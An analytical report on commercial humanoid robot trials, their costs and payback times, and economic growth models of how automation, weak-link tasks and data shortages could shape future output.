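Service work has grown faster than factory work since then. ITHome reports that Agibot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, while factory and warehouse projects are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Robots from the Chinese maker Galbot have moved from a pilot to daily operation in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan. Shops are a demanding place to start because the stock keeps changing and the robots have to run around the clock, which exposes failures that laboratory tests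 miss.

With this mix of buyers, humanoid robots can collect little training data as a by-product of useful work, because a large share of them either perform for audiences or need a human operator to produce data.

### Four deployments

The best-known factory trial was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where robots from the US start-up Figure AI loaded sheet-metal parts. Over 11 months they ran for 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and helped build over 30,000 cars, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026). That is about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid robots in factories* describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. A single robot on that schedule would reach 1,250 hours in 25 weeks, so it cannot have worked those shifts for the whole 11 months.

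International Business Times gives no source for these numbers, which are probably Figure's own. It also doesn't report an error rate or how often a person had to step in. BMW evidently found the results good enough to continue, since it is expanding its trials to Europe with newer models.

Agibot's trial at Longcheer Technology, an electronics manufacturer in Nanchang, was shorter and more intensive. Eight robots worked around the clock on a tablet production line from 23 to 28 June 2026, loading, unloading and moving products to within a millimetre. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) also reports that they sorted good products from faulty ones with a 100% success rate. Six full days of work by eight robots would total 1,152 hours, close to the BMW figure.

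This account comes from Agibot, mainly from its senior vice-president, Yao Maoqing. It omits speed, the number of products sorted and any mention of human help, so the perfect score is hard to judge. Yao said the first workstation took about four months to set up, while each later copy took one to two weeks. If the same holds in other factories, the second robot on a job will be much easier to install than the first.

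In the United States, Agility Robotics' Digit carries totes (plastic storage bins) in warehouses run by the logistics company GXO. It has moved more than 100,000 of them under a multi-year rental contract, according to New Market Pitch. Because GXO is a paying customer, this is better evidence of usefulness than a demonstration. But the total is small. At the BMW robots' pace, one machine would move 100,000 totes in about 1,400 hours, less than a full-time worker's year. Digit's speed can't be calculated without the number of robots and the hours they worked, and the tote count doesn't show how often Digit fails.

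Tesla's Optimus is the least documented. Tesla aims to build a million a year, but International Business Times describes only early factory testing, with no task, hours or error rate. The number of robots is also uncertain. Counterpoint credited Tesla with nearly 5% of 2025 installations, or roughly 800 robots, while Omdia put its shipments at a few hundred or fewer, according to Fortune (2026).

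None of these accounts compares the robot with a person doing the same job. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". In early 2026, UBS analysts expected that only a small proportion of that year's robots would be able to do simple tasks autonomously outside entertainment and robot training (*UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors*, 2026).

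### Hands, batteries and wear

Todd writes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that today's robots barely have the dexterity of a toddler. Part of the difficulty is mechanical, since the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (the motor units that move joints) in each hand, by Denain and Rivière's count, and every one adds cost and can break. Touch is another problem. Cosima du Pasquier, who founded a company to give robots that sense, told Fortune (2025) that humanoid robotics still needs a lot of research.

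Figure's latest robot has fingertip sensors that detect a force of 3 grams, and the Agibot spin-off AgiLink advertises a hand with touch sensing over its whole surface. AgiLink has made over 15,000 dexterous hands, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). Agibot had built 20,000 robots by September. Even if every AgiLink hand went to an Agibot robot, they would equip only about 7,500 robots, so many of the rest probably have simpler hands or grippers.

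Denain and Rivière argue that logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing do not need full dexterity, and that robots with good software can do precise work using basic grippers. The jobs at BMW, Longcheer and GXO fit this argument, since they consist mostly of picking things up, moving them and putting them down. Wiring a house or repairing a pump would require a far more dexterous hand.

Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a battery charge, while a shift lasts eight to twelve, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. A ten-hour shift takes three to five charges. Factories can swap the battery pack in a few minutes or charge the robot quickly during breaks, and some makers already sell robots with swappable packs. This looks like the easiest hardware problem to solve, though swapping requires buying spare packs and having a person or machine change them.

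Much less is known about how humanoids wear. According to UBS, actuators account for roughly half of a humanoid's cost, and its analysts question whether such complicated machines can run continuously, survive falls and cope with dust. The public record is too short to answer these questions. All 1,250 hours at BMW amount to about seven and a half weeks of continuous operation, while factories expect their equipment to last for years.

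### Mistakes and supervision

A robot also has to recover when something goes wrong, because one dropped part can hold up everything behind it on a production line. Phyllis Wang, an analyst at UBS, compares today's mass-produced humanoids to Level 3 on the five-level scale for self-driving cars, meaning they can handle a defined set of tasks under supervision. *Repeat Purchase Rate Is Top Indicator to Evaluate Humanoid Robot Industry* (Zhang, 2026) quotes her view that AI models and the lack of training data remain significant bottlenecks.

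Interact Analysis says humanoid robots face a trade-off between working autonomously, working well enough to repay their cost, and handling many different tasks. A remote operator can help a robot that gets stuck, but the operator's wages reduce the savings. Engineers can make the robot more reliable by restricting it to one task, but then a cheaper specialised machine may do the job just as well.

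The first profitable humanoids may be remotely controlled rather than autonomous. Interact Analysis expects early commercial use in dangerous places, and where an operator in a low-wage region can do work in a high-wage one. China's State Grid, for example, plans to buy 500 humanoids this year for work on live power lines. A robot that keeps people away from the wires is worth paying for even if it is slow and needs an operator.

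### Safety beside people

Factories usually keep powerful robot arms behind fences, or fit sensors that stop them when someone comes close. Cutting the power makes a fixed arm much safer, but a robot balancing on two legs may fall when it loses power, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Engineers therefore need other ways to stop these robots safely, and buyers need an agreed way to test those methods.

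Interact Analysis considers the lack of established safety standards and regulations a key barrier to using humanoids around people. This weakens the case for a robot shaped to fit human workplaces, because a factory that has to clear people out of the area could often use an arm on a wheeled base instead. Putting a humanoid's upper body on wheels avoids much of the risk of falling, but the robot can no longer climb stairs, and its arms can still hit someone.

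### What a robot costs and when it pays for itself

Humanoid robots sold for an average of roughly $24,000 in 2025, based on IDC's figures of about $440 million in revenue from 18,000 robots. The average is misleading because it mixes small robots with large ones. Unitree sells its G1 for $13,500, mostly to researchers and entertainers. UBTECH, which makes full-size robots for factories, earned $118 million from 1,079 of them, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). That is about $109,000 each, though the revenue includes some services. Tesla's target price for Optimus is $20,000 to $30,000.

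A simple calculation shows how much depends on the work a robot gets done. The number of weeks it takes to repay its price is

payback time = *P* ÷ (*w* × *s* × *h* − *c*),

where *P* is the price, *w* is the hourly cost of the labour it replaces, *s* is its speed compared with a person's, *h* is the hours it works each week, and *c* is the weekly cost of repairs, electricity and supervision.

Suppose a $30,000 robot replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. If it works as fast as a person, 24 hours a day, with no running costs, it saves $5,040 a week and pays for itself in six weeks. At half human speed and 40 hours a week, it saves $600 a week and takes 50 weeks. The table varies the other assumptions, but supervisors always cost $30 an hour, and repairs and electricity are always free.

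| Price | Labour cost per hour | Speed | Hours per week | Supervision | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $30 | Human speed | 168 | None | 6 weeks |
| $30,000 | $30 | Half | 40 | None | 50 weeks |
| $30,000 | $30 | Half | 40 | One person per four robots | 100 weeks |
| $30,000 | $30 | Half | 40 | One person per two robots | Never |
| $109,000 | $30 | Half | 40 | None | 3.5 years |
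| $30,000 | $6 | Half | 40 | None | 4.8 years |

Supervision makes the biggest difference to whether a robot saves money. A robot at half speed produces $15 worth of work an hour, so a supervisor paid $30 an hour has to look after more than two robots before the employer saves anything. The same robot could save or waste money depending on how much human help it needs, and that data is missing for BMW, Longcheer and GXO.

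A robot also saves its owner less where wages are lower. The $6 in the last row is only an assumption, but about 75% of the humanoids delivered in 2025 went to customers in China, where factory labour costs much less than in the United States.

A robot also has to last long enough to earn back its price. In the 50-week case, it breaks even after 2,000 hours of work, more than the robot ran in the whole BMW pilot. Renting moves this risk to the maker. The Norwegian company 1X rents out its home robot NEO for $499 a month, the price of about 17 hours of labour at $30 an hour. If NEO worked at half a person's speed, it would have to do about eight hours of useful work a week to be worth the rent.

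Agibot's head of supply chain, Zhan Kun, says the main obstacle to large-scale adoption of humanoid robots is finding commercially viable uses, not manufacturing capacity. Phyllis Wang agrees that the bottleneck is the product itself. If humanoids reliably paid for themselves within a year, factories would be ordering them by the thousand. For now, building more of them would do little to speed up production, and a shortage would matter only once they worked well enough to be worth buying. Wang is watching for repeat orders from the industrial customers who took the first ones as a sign that they do.

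## Growth models: when machines can do every task, and when some stay human

If humanoid robots became good enough for factories to order them by the thousand, they would be an unusual kind of capital, because they could do the jobs of the people who run machines. Economists study the effect on growth with models, which are sets of equations for how much an economy produces and how much of that is reinvested. In some models the economy grows by more than 30% a year, while in others incomes are only about 13% above trend in 2060. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about the last tasks that people still do.

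### Why growth fades when only capital grows

Imagine an economy with a fixed number of workers and no new inventions. Every year it invests a share *s* of its output *Y* in new capital, while a share *δ* of its existing capital *K* wears out. Its capital then grows at the rate

*s* × (*Y* ÷ *K*) − *δ*.

Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with an economy that invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year and has capital worth 2.5 years of output. Yearly investment therefore equals 8% of the capital stock (20% ÷ 2.5), and after the 5% loss the stock grows 3% a year.

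That rate can't last while the workforce stays the same, because capital has diminishing returns. Output grows more slowly than capital until capital is worth four years of output and all investment goes on replacing worn-out equipment. If capital earns a third of income, growth stops when output is about 26% above its starting point. Investing 40% of output instead of 20% would raise that figure to about 80%, but growth would still stop.

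### What changes when machines do the work

Now suppose robots can do everything the workers did. Doubling the capital stock doubles the robots along with the equipment they use, so output doubles too. Economists write this as

*Y* = *AK*,

where *A* is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey they revised in 2025, describe *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Because *Y* ÷ *K* no longer falls as capital accumulates, the economy keeps growing at

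*sA* − *δ*.

The table gives this growth rate for several values of *A* and *s*, with 5% of capital wearing out each year. The rates are continuous, so 75% means doubling in about 11 months.

| Yearly output per dollar of capital | 20% of output invested | 50% invested | 80% invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% | 15% | 27% |
| $1 | 15% | 45% | 75% |
| $2 | 35% | 95% | 155% |

The first entry is the same 3% as before. Full automation stops growth from fading, but growth only becomes fast if the machines are also very productive or people invest much more. If the machines lasted about five years, so that 20% wore out each year, the economy in the first entry would instead shrink by 12% a year. Economists can estimate *A* from tables of what industries buy from one another, but nobody knows how long a humanoid robot lasts in daily factory use.

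How much people would invest is also hard to predict. Trammell and Korinek note that higher returns could lead people to save more or less. Income would shift from wage earners to owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of their income, but much of that capital could belong to retired people who want to spend it. But if technology keeps raising *A*, standard assumptions about saving imply that people would not reduce their saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

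Household consumption might grow more slowly than the stock of machines. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines build more machines without human help, but producing the goods and services people consume still takes workers. If capital earns a third of the income in that consumer sector, consumption grows a third as fast as capital, so a machine stock growing by 30% a year would raise consumption by about 10% a year. If machines were an even poorer substitute for workers there, consumption would eventually grow only as fast as workers became more productive.

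Land is in fixed supply, so it could bring back diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. If the share were 5% and land combined with other inputs according to a standard equation, long-run growth would be about twenty times the rate of technological progress, so technology that improved by 1% a year would support growth of 20% a year. A resource that nothing could replace would eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek doubt that any such limit is close, because people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

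### Models with fast growth

The economist Robin Hanson published an early estimate in 2001, using a model that *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) summarises. In his model, machines are expensive at first and take only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, but they eventually do most jobs. Output grows by 4.3% a year before the change and afterwards at roughly the rate at which computing improves, which Hanson put at 40% a year. The time output takes to double falls from more than 16 years to about two.

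In this model, growth depends on how fast computing gets cheaper, because computers do the work. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, it also buys 40% more labour. A humanoid robot also needs motors, gearboxes and a battery, and there is little reason to expect those parts to improve as fast as computers. For work that needs a body, growth would probably be slower than Hanson's figure.

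Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for growth above 30% a year. Their model has no technological progress after the AI arrives. Investment goes into ordinary capital and into more AI workers, and the economy produces more because it has more of both. They estimate that computing hardware able to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, investing 20% of output is enough to reach 30% growth. More generally, if each AI worker costs *c* dollars, the share of output that has to go into investment is at least

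(*c* ÷ 150,000)<sup>0.7</sup>.

This estimate counts only computing. Adding a $30,000 robot body to each AI worker brings the cost to $45,000 and raises the necessary investment to 43% of output. With a body at UBTECH's average price of $109,000, the necessary investment rises to 88%. But a robot that worked around the clock at human speed would do the work of about four full-time employees, so even the more expensive body would cost about $26,000 per worker replaced. The formula also treats wear as negligible, which is optimistic for a machine with dozens of moving joints.

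In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms start building robots once the cost of replacing one worker with robots falls below about twice the amount of capital per worker, assuming capital earns a third of income. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States, $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, put that threshold at around $850,000. This estimate ignores repairs and assumes robots last as long as buildings and other equipment. Even so, today's humanoids cost far less, so price is not the main obstacle.

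Trammell and Korinek also conclude from the same model that if machines that can do all work are possible, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, even without a sudden advance in AI.

Davidson asked whether AI could push world economic growth above 30% a year. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he gave this a 30% probability by the end of the century, assuming somebody develops sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even over the same period. They reviewed nine objections, including regulation, scarce inputs and a preference for human-made goods, and found none decisive. They considered regulation among the more serious, but they think blocking such growth would generally require lasting cooperation between countries.

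They also warn against too much confidence in their own estimate, because it applies economic models to conditions that no economy has yet experienced.

### Automating research is a different matter

AI could also speed up growth by doing research. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, but automating research alone might not. The outcome depends partly on whether thousands of AI researchers can work productively in parallel or would mostly repeat one another's work.

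Erdil and Besiroglu's equations show why production matters so much. They use an estimate that, in the United States, 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%, because ideas get harder to find. More output pays for more research and more capital, which raise output again. This cycle accelerates if

0.32 + *β* > 1,

where *β* is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%.

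If AI does all the research but people still do the production, *β* stays at about a third. The sum is 0.65, and each round of the cycle adds less than the one before. If machines also do the production, *β* is close to 1 and the sum is about 1.32, so growth accelerates. *β* only has to reach 0.68 for this to happen, so machines don't need to replace people perfectly. By this reasoning, an AI scientist without robots would make useful discoveries but probably wouldn't cause explosive growth, unless it found ideas much more easily than human researchers do or invented the robots.

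Other models give less clear-cut results. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes earlier work by Aghion and colleagues in which hard-to-improve sectors keep growth bounded even when AI replaces people in research. It also describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

### Weak links

All the fast-growth results above require machines to replace people in most or all work. Jones and Tonetti study the transition, when some essential tasks still need people. In their model, output depends on many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When *σ* is below one, every task is essential, so a limited amount of any one task keeps output finite even if the others are unlimited.

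With an elasticity of 0.5 and tasks of equal importance, the equation is simple:

output = 1 ÷ (the average of 1 ÷ *Y*<sub>i</sub>),

where *Y*<sub>i</sub> is the amount done of task *i*. Suppose the amount of every task is 1, so output is also 1. Then machines make half the tasks free and unlimited. Those tasks drop out of the average, because one divided by an infinite amount is zero. If the workers in the other half stay where they are and nobody joins them, output is 1 ÷ ½, or 2. Half of all work has become free, and output has only doubled.

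Output is higher if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks instead of staying at home. If they all move, twice as many people do each of those tasks, and output is 1 ÷ (½ × ½), or 4.

If a share *h* of tasks stays human and the elasticity σ is below one, output rises by a factor of (1 ÷ *h*)<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup> when workers stay in their current tasks and (1 ÷ *h*)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup> when they move to the tasks that stay human.

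| Elasticity | Half of tasks free: workers stay | Workers move | 19 in 20 tasks free: workers stay | Workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | No gain | 2 times | No gain | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 20 times | 400 times |

Most of the gain comes when few human tasks remain, so Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

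### Does one human task in twenty still allow twenty-fold growth?

Binder replies to the weak-link argument that output could still grow twenty-fold if one task in twenty needed a person. The table supports him if workers can change jobs. Moving everyone into the twentieth of tasks that still need people puts twenty times as many workers on each, so output can grow twenty-fold even at an elasticity near zero, where more of one task can't make up for less of another. If workers can't move, output still grows twenty-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, but less than fourfold at 0.3.

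Workers would need time to change occupations, since an accountant would have to retrain to become an electrician. The calculation also assumes the machines' output is unlimited, so its result is an upper limit.

The possible gain also depends on whether the one in twenty left to people is a share of all tasks or only of the work people do now. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of the tasks in the US private business sector in 2023. Going from 19% human tasks to 5% would put only 3.8 times as many people on each remaining task. With their equations and the present division of income between labour and capital, the largest possible gain is then about fourfold with an elasticity near zero, eight- or ninefold at 0.3 and 25-fold at 0.5. Binder's figure is reasonable if he means a twentieth of the work people do now, but fairly optimistic if he means a twentieth of all tasks.

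Even the full twenty-fold gain would raise growth only temporarily. It would mean growth of 35% a year if spread over ten years, enough to pass Davidson's threshold, or about 6% a year if spread over fifty. After that, output could grow only as fast as people improved at the tasks they still did, which Jones and Tonetti assume is about 0.5% a year.

### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

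Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly machines have taken over tasks by combining official US data on output, wages and capital with a history of automation generated by ChatGPT. The data for private business cover 1950 to 2023. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each industry had always needed and that people could in principle do, such as engine assembly in car making, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade.

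By this count, machines did about a third of private-sector tasks in 1950. Since then they have taken over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had kept improving machines after 1950 but given them no new tasks, the private sector would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

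The ChatGPT estimates are the least reliable part of this method. If automation happened at half the estimated speed, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results.

In their simulation of the future, automation raises output, more output pays for more research, and research improves machines until they can take over more tasks. The often-quoted gains of 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060 come from that January version. In March they lowered the elasticity and added a second scenario, where machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

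| | January version | March, past pattern continues | March, computer industry's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Machines' yearly improvement beyond people's | 5 points | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Income per person in 2040, against trend | 4% higher | About 3% higher | About 2.4 times |
| Income per person in 2060, against trend | 19% higher | 13% higher | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks stay human |

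The equations no longer describe a real economy once income becomes "infinite", but growth in the fast scenario is already close to 10% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti consider their two March scenarios extremes and expect something in between.

There may be a newer version. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, mentions an elasticity of 0.2 and growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, and neither number matches the January or March text.

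Small changes to the assumptions can matter a lot even in the slow scenario. In January, Jones and Tonetti also tried a one-time 25% increase in research productivity, which raised income after twenty years from 4% to 22% above trend. The 4% figure therefore depends on AI making research no more productive than past automation would suggest.

These simulations represent robots only as capital. The model omits limits on robot factories' capacity and delays in getting parts, so it is too optimistic about how fast firms could replace workers once the technology existed. But it also assumes that investment stays at 20% of output, however profitable robots become, and that machines take over tasks gradually, which rules out a general-purpose robot that learns many jobs at about the same time.

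### Why physical work could be the last weak link

Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox as a reason to expect machines to take over physical tasks last. The paradox is that tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and the reverse. Human walking, vision and dexterity improved over millions of years of evolution, which did little to prepare people for chess or difficult mathematics. In the model, machines therefore tend to take over first where human labour is expensive, and people keep the work that comes naturally to them. Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to stay human for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused patient with dementia at night.

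They calculate how much this could limit an economy with excellent AI and no capable robots. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume half of that pays for cognitive work. If AI did this work in unlimited amounts, GDP would rise by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5 and by just under 20% with an elasticity of 0.3.

Those figures exclude any output from the displaced office workers. If they moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would double in the 0.5 case and rise by nearly half in the 0.3 case. If robots then did all the physical work at no cost, output in the 0.5 case would rise from twice its original level to three times. This immediate gain is fairly modest because buildings and equipment have become the scarce input. But robots can make more of those, so the economy could then keep growing at the *sA* − *δ* rate, and this continued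 growth is the robots' main contribution in this example.

Moravec's paradox also makes the last weak links less restrictive than the equal-task formula suggests. If people can do the remaining tasks quickly and cheaply, each task needs relatively few workers, so a given workforce can get more of them done. The paradox describes what was hard to automate before robots began to learn from recorded movement. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a growth model with data as an input, in which the economy approaches full automation in the long run.

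Some work may stay human without slowing the rest of the economy. Trammell and Korinek cite a list by Korinek that includes childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, where customers may want a person. They compare this work to horses, which people still spend a lot of money on even though transport no longer depends on them. Human work could still limit how many robots a factory builds if the factory depends on it, for example if only a person can repair one of its pumps.

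### Gradual automation or a general-purpose robot

In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, incomes over the next 75 years are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks stay human forever. Incomes over that period depend on how quickly machines take over the other tasks.

Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about the pace of automation, and expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by around the end of the decade. Human weak links would then mostly disappear, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would stop mattering. Energy and other physical inputs would limit growth instead. On these assumptions, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and says that Jones and Tonetti's model should produce a similar result with the same automation dates.

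That is probably right, so the model can't settle the argument. Growth theory can show how much depends on machines doing the remaining human tasks, but not when they will be able to do them. The historical data can't show this either, because they end between 2017 and 2023, before any general-purpose robot was on sale in quantity. Estimates of the elasticity have the same limitation. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on studies of how firms substitute capital for labour, which typically find values between 0.3 and 0.7, but all of those studies cover economies in which no machine could do most of a worker's job.

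Bayesian Investor's date depends on the claim that robot software already learns about as well as people do and mostly needs more data and computing. Bayesian Investor bases this partly on the rapid rise in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and expects that trend to carry over to physical work. The robot experiments only partly support that, since even AgiBot's best-trained model failed more than half of its attempts.

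## How far a shortage of data would slow automation

If robots mostly need more data, the pace of automation depends on how fast that data accumulates and how much each task requires. In *Data-Driven Automation*, the MIT economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia model an economy where machines gradually take over every task as data accumulates, though the last few can take extremely long. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow AI only modestly. It predicts that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a burst of progress in AI software. The main disagreement is over whether the amount of data needed per task will stay the same or fall.

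### How work produces data in the model

Output in the model depends on many tasks:

*Y* = (average of *y*<sub>i</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>,

where *Y* is total output, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the amount done of task *i*, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. This is the weak-link equation from the growth models, written for any elasticity. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, people or machines can do each task:

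*y*<sub>i</sub> = *ψ*<sub>L</sub> × *l*<sub>i</sub> + *ψ*<sub>i</sub> × *k*<sub>i</sub>.

Here *l*<sub>i</sub> is the number of workers on the task and *ψ*<sub>L</sub> is what one worker produces, while *k*<sub>i</sub> is the number of machines and *ψ*<sub>i</sub> is what one machine produces. Workers are equally productive in every task, but a machine's output depends on data:

*ψ*<sub>i</sub> = *f*<sub>i</sub> × *D*<sub>i</sub><sup>η</sup>.

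*D*<sub>i</sub> is the stock of data about the task, and *f*<sub>i</sub> measures how much machines gain from data of that kind. The exponent *η* lies between 0 and 1, so each extra hour of data helps less than the one before. With *η* at 0.2, the value in most of the paper's simulations, twice as much data makes a machine only 15% more productive. Doubling its productivity takes 32 times as much data.

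Doing a task produces the data needed to automate it. The stock of data for a task equals the starting stock plus the total amount of that task done since, by people or machines. An electrician who wires a house therefore adds to the data that will eventually let a machine wire one.

This assumption fits self-driving cars, which record as they drive, much better than it fits electricians, whose work mostly goes unrecorded. Farboodi, Koh and Xia acknowledge that AI can't yet do some tasks at all, and that companies hire people specifically to produce training data for those tasks. They expect this "cold start" problem to pass. It could last longer in the physical trades, although developers already use wearable devices and remote-controlled robots to collect data on purpose, which the model also leaves out.

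Firms again use whichever is cheaper, so people may keep a task that a machine could do.

### When machines take over everything

Suppose first that data about one task is useless for any other. Machines then take over all tasks in the long run if

*σ* ≤ 1 ÷ *η*.

Because *η* is less than one, 1 ÷ *η* is more than one, so any elasticity of one or below meets the condition. That includes the 0.3 to 0.7 that studies of capital and labour typically find.

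When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, producing more of the well-recorded ones adds little value because the tasks that lag behind hold back output. Among the tasks they already do, machines therefore go disproportionately to those with the least data, and their work there helps the data catch up. People also keep adding data in the tasks that machines don't yet do.

If *σ* is greater than 1 ÷ *η*, and tasks differ enough in how well machines learn from their data, machines instead become concentrated in the tasks with the most data. Those tasks gain still more data, and people keep some of the others permanently. With *η* at 0.2, this requires an elasticity above 5, meaning that buyers switch very readily from one task's output to another's. That is hard to believe of a whole economy, because many outputs, such as software and plumbing repairs, can't replace each other.

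Wages rise at first and then level off if machines end up doing every task, but they keep growing if people still do some tasks.

### How long the last tasks take

Full automation in the long run says little about speed. With a fixed number of machines, and *σ* below 1 ÷ *η*, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls in proportion to

*t*<sup>−η/(1−η)</sup>,

where *t* is time. Mathematicians call this a power law. If *η* is one-third, the exponent is −½ and the human share falls with the square root of time, so halving it means waiting until four times as much time has passed. Exponential decline takes the same time for every halving. The table starts both with people doing half of all tasks in year 10 and gives them the same first halving.

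| Human share of tasks | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root decline | Year 10 | Year 40 | Year 160 | Year 640 |
| Exponential decline | Year 10 | Year 40 | Year 70 | Year 100 |

Under square-root decline, each halving takes three times as long as all the time before it. With *η* at 0.2, total elapsed time would have to grow 16-fold for the share to halve. Past automation looks closer to the exponential row, since Jones and Tonetti estimate that 2% of remaining human tasks are automated each year, which implies a halving about every 34 years.

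Output would also grow slowly. If all tasks are alike, output doubles each time the human share halves. In the square-root case, the share halves between years 160 and 640, so output would grow by about 0.14% a year over that period.

The model isn't fitted to a calendar, so these years only illustrate the shape of the curve. Automation can also start fast in the model. While data inherited from the past still outweighs new data, the human share of tasks falls roughly in a straight line, and in one of the paper's simulations machines take over about 95% of tasks before progress visibly slows. The last few percent take much longer, which would matter mostly because those tasks could be weak links that limit the output of the whole economy.

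### When data about one task helps with another

Now suppose that data carries over between tasks, which economists call a data spillover. A machine's productivity then depends on a weighted total of all data,

*A*<sub>i</sub> = average of *W*(*i*, *j*) × *D*<sub>j</sub>,

where *W*(*i*, *j*) measures how much data about task *j* helps with task *i*. If data about every task can help every other task, directly or through a chain, machines eventually take over everything, whatever the values of *σ* and *η*. Sorting parcels might help a robot learn to stack shelves, for example, and stacking shelves might help it learn to load a van.

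In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's simulations, spillovers that spread data across more tasks barely change the long-run pace of automation when tasks are hard to substitute, because the economy was already balancing data between them. Stronger spillovers give automation a single boost, after which it continues about as slowly as before.

The equation also assumes that data about one task can substitute for data about another. The paper sketches an alternative where a machine needs several kinds of data at once and, in the extreme case, the scarcest kind determines the pace of automation. Robots may fit this alternative better, since more hours of video can't replace missing records of grip force.

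It is still unclear how much training on one kind of data helps with other tasks. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who sees some evidence that training on code improves a model's general reasoning but would like a lot more. The robot experiments also had mixed results, with no carry-over to working a zip.

### Office work first, physical trades later

Farboodi, Koh and Xia also divide the economy into a core, where data is plentiful and each task's data helps the others, and a periphery that gets little help from it. Useful data in the periphery is

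*A*<sub>P</sub> = *w*<sub>CP</sub> × *D*<sub>C</sub> + *w*<sub>PP</sub> × *D*<sub>P</sub>,

where *D*<sub>C</sub> and *D*<sub>P</sub> are the data produced in the core and the periphery. The weight *w*<sub>CP</sub> measures how much core data helps the periphery, and *w*<sub>PP</sub> how much the periphery's own data helps.

The paper's example of a core is software. Other office work could belong there too, because it leaves digital records, and the physical trades would be a natural periphery. A plumbing robot would learn little from office records (*w*<sub>CP</sub> is small), and little plumbing has been recorded (*D*<sub>P</sub> is small). Machines could then be doing nearly all office work but almost no plumbing.

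Machines enter the periphery once the output of one machine there reaches

(*Lα* ÷ *K*(1 − *α*))<sup>1/σ</sup> × *ψ*<sub>C</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>.

*L* is the number of workers, *K* the number of machines, *α* the core's share of tasks, and *ψ*<sub>C</sub> the output of a machine in the core, where one unit of output is what one worker produces.

The paper concludes that a stronger core can delay automation in the periphery by drawing in machines that could have worked there. But by this formula, that happens only when *σ* is above one. If core machines become ten times as productive, the productivity a machine in the periphery needs to be worth using rises to about three times its previous level when *σ* is 2, and falls to a tenth of that level when *σ* is 0.5.

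When office output becomes abundant but people still need plumbing to use it, plumbers become expensive relative to machines, and even a slow, clumsy robot is worth buying. With realistic elasticities, rapid progress in office AI should therefore make physical robots pay for themselves sooner.

This result assumes that machines can switch freely between tasks. A data centre can't fix a pipe, so there could be an incentive to use robots years before there are enough of them.

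Firms also have too little reason to send machines where data is scarce. In the model, whoever does so bears the cost, while everyone can use the data. When *σ* is below 1 ÷ *η*, a planner who cared about future output would initially put more machines into data-poor tasks than the market does, and in a simulation this speeds up automation. In practice, that could mean subsidising robots in homes and repair shops before they are profitable. But real companies often keep their recordings private, so a subsidy might also have to require them to share.

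### Why reinvestment turns slow automation into explosive growth

The power law assumes a fixed number of machines. If people can reinvest output in more machines, the same model produces explosive growth. More machines produce more output and therefore more data, the data makes every machine more productive, and the extra output pays for more machines.

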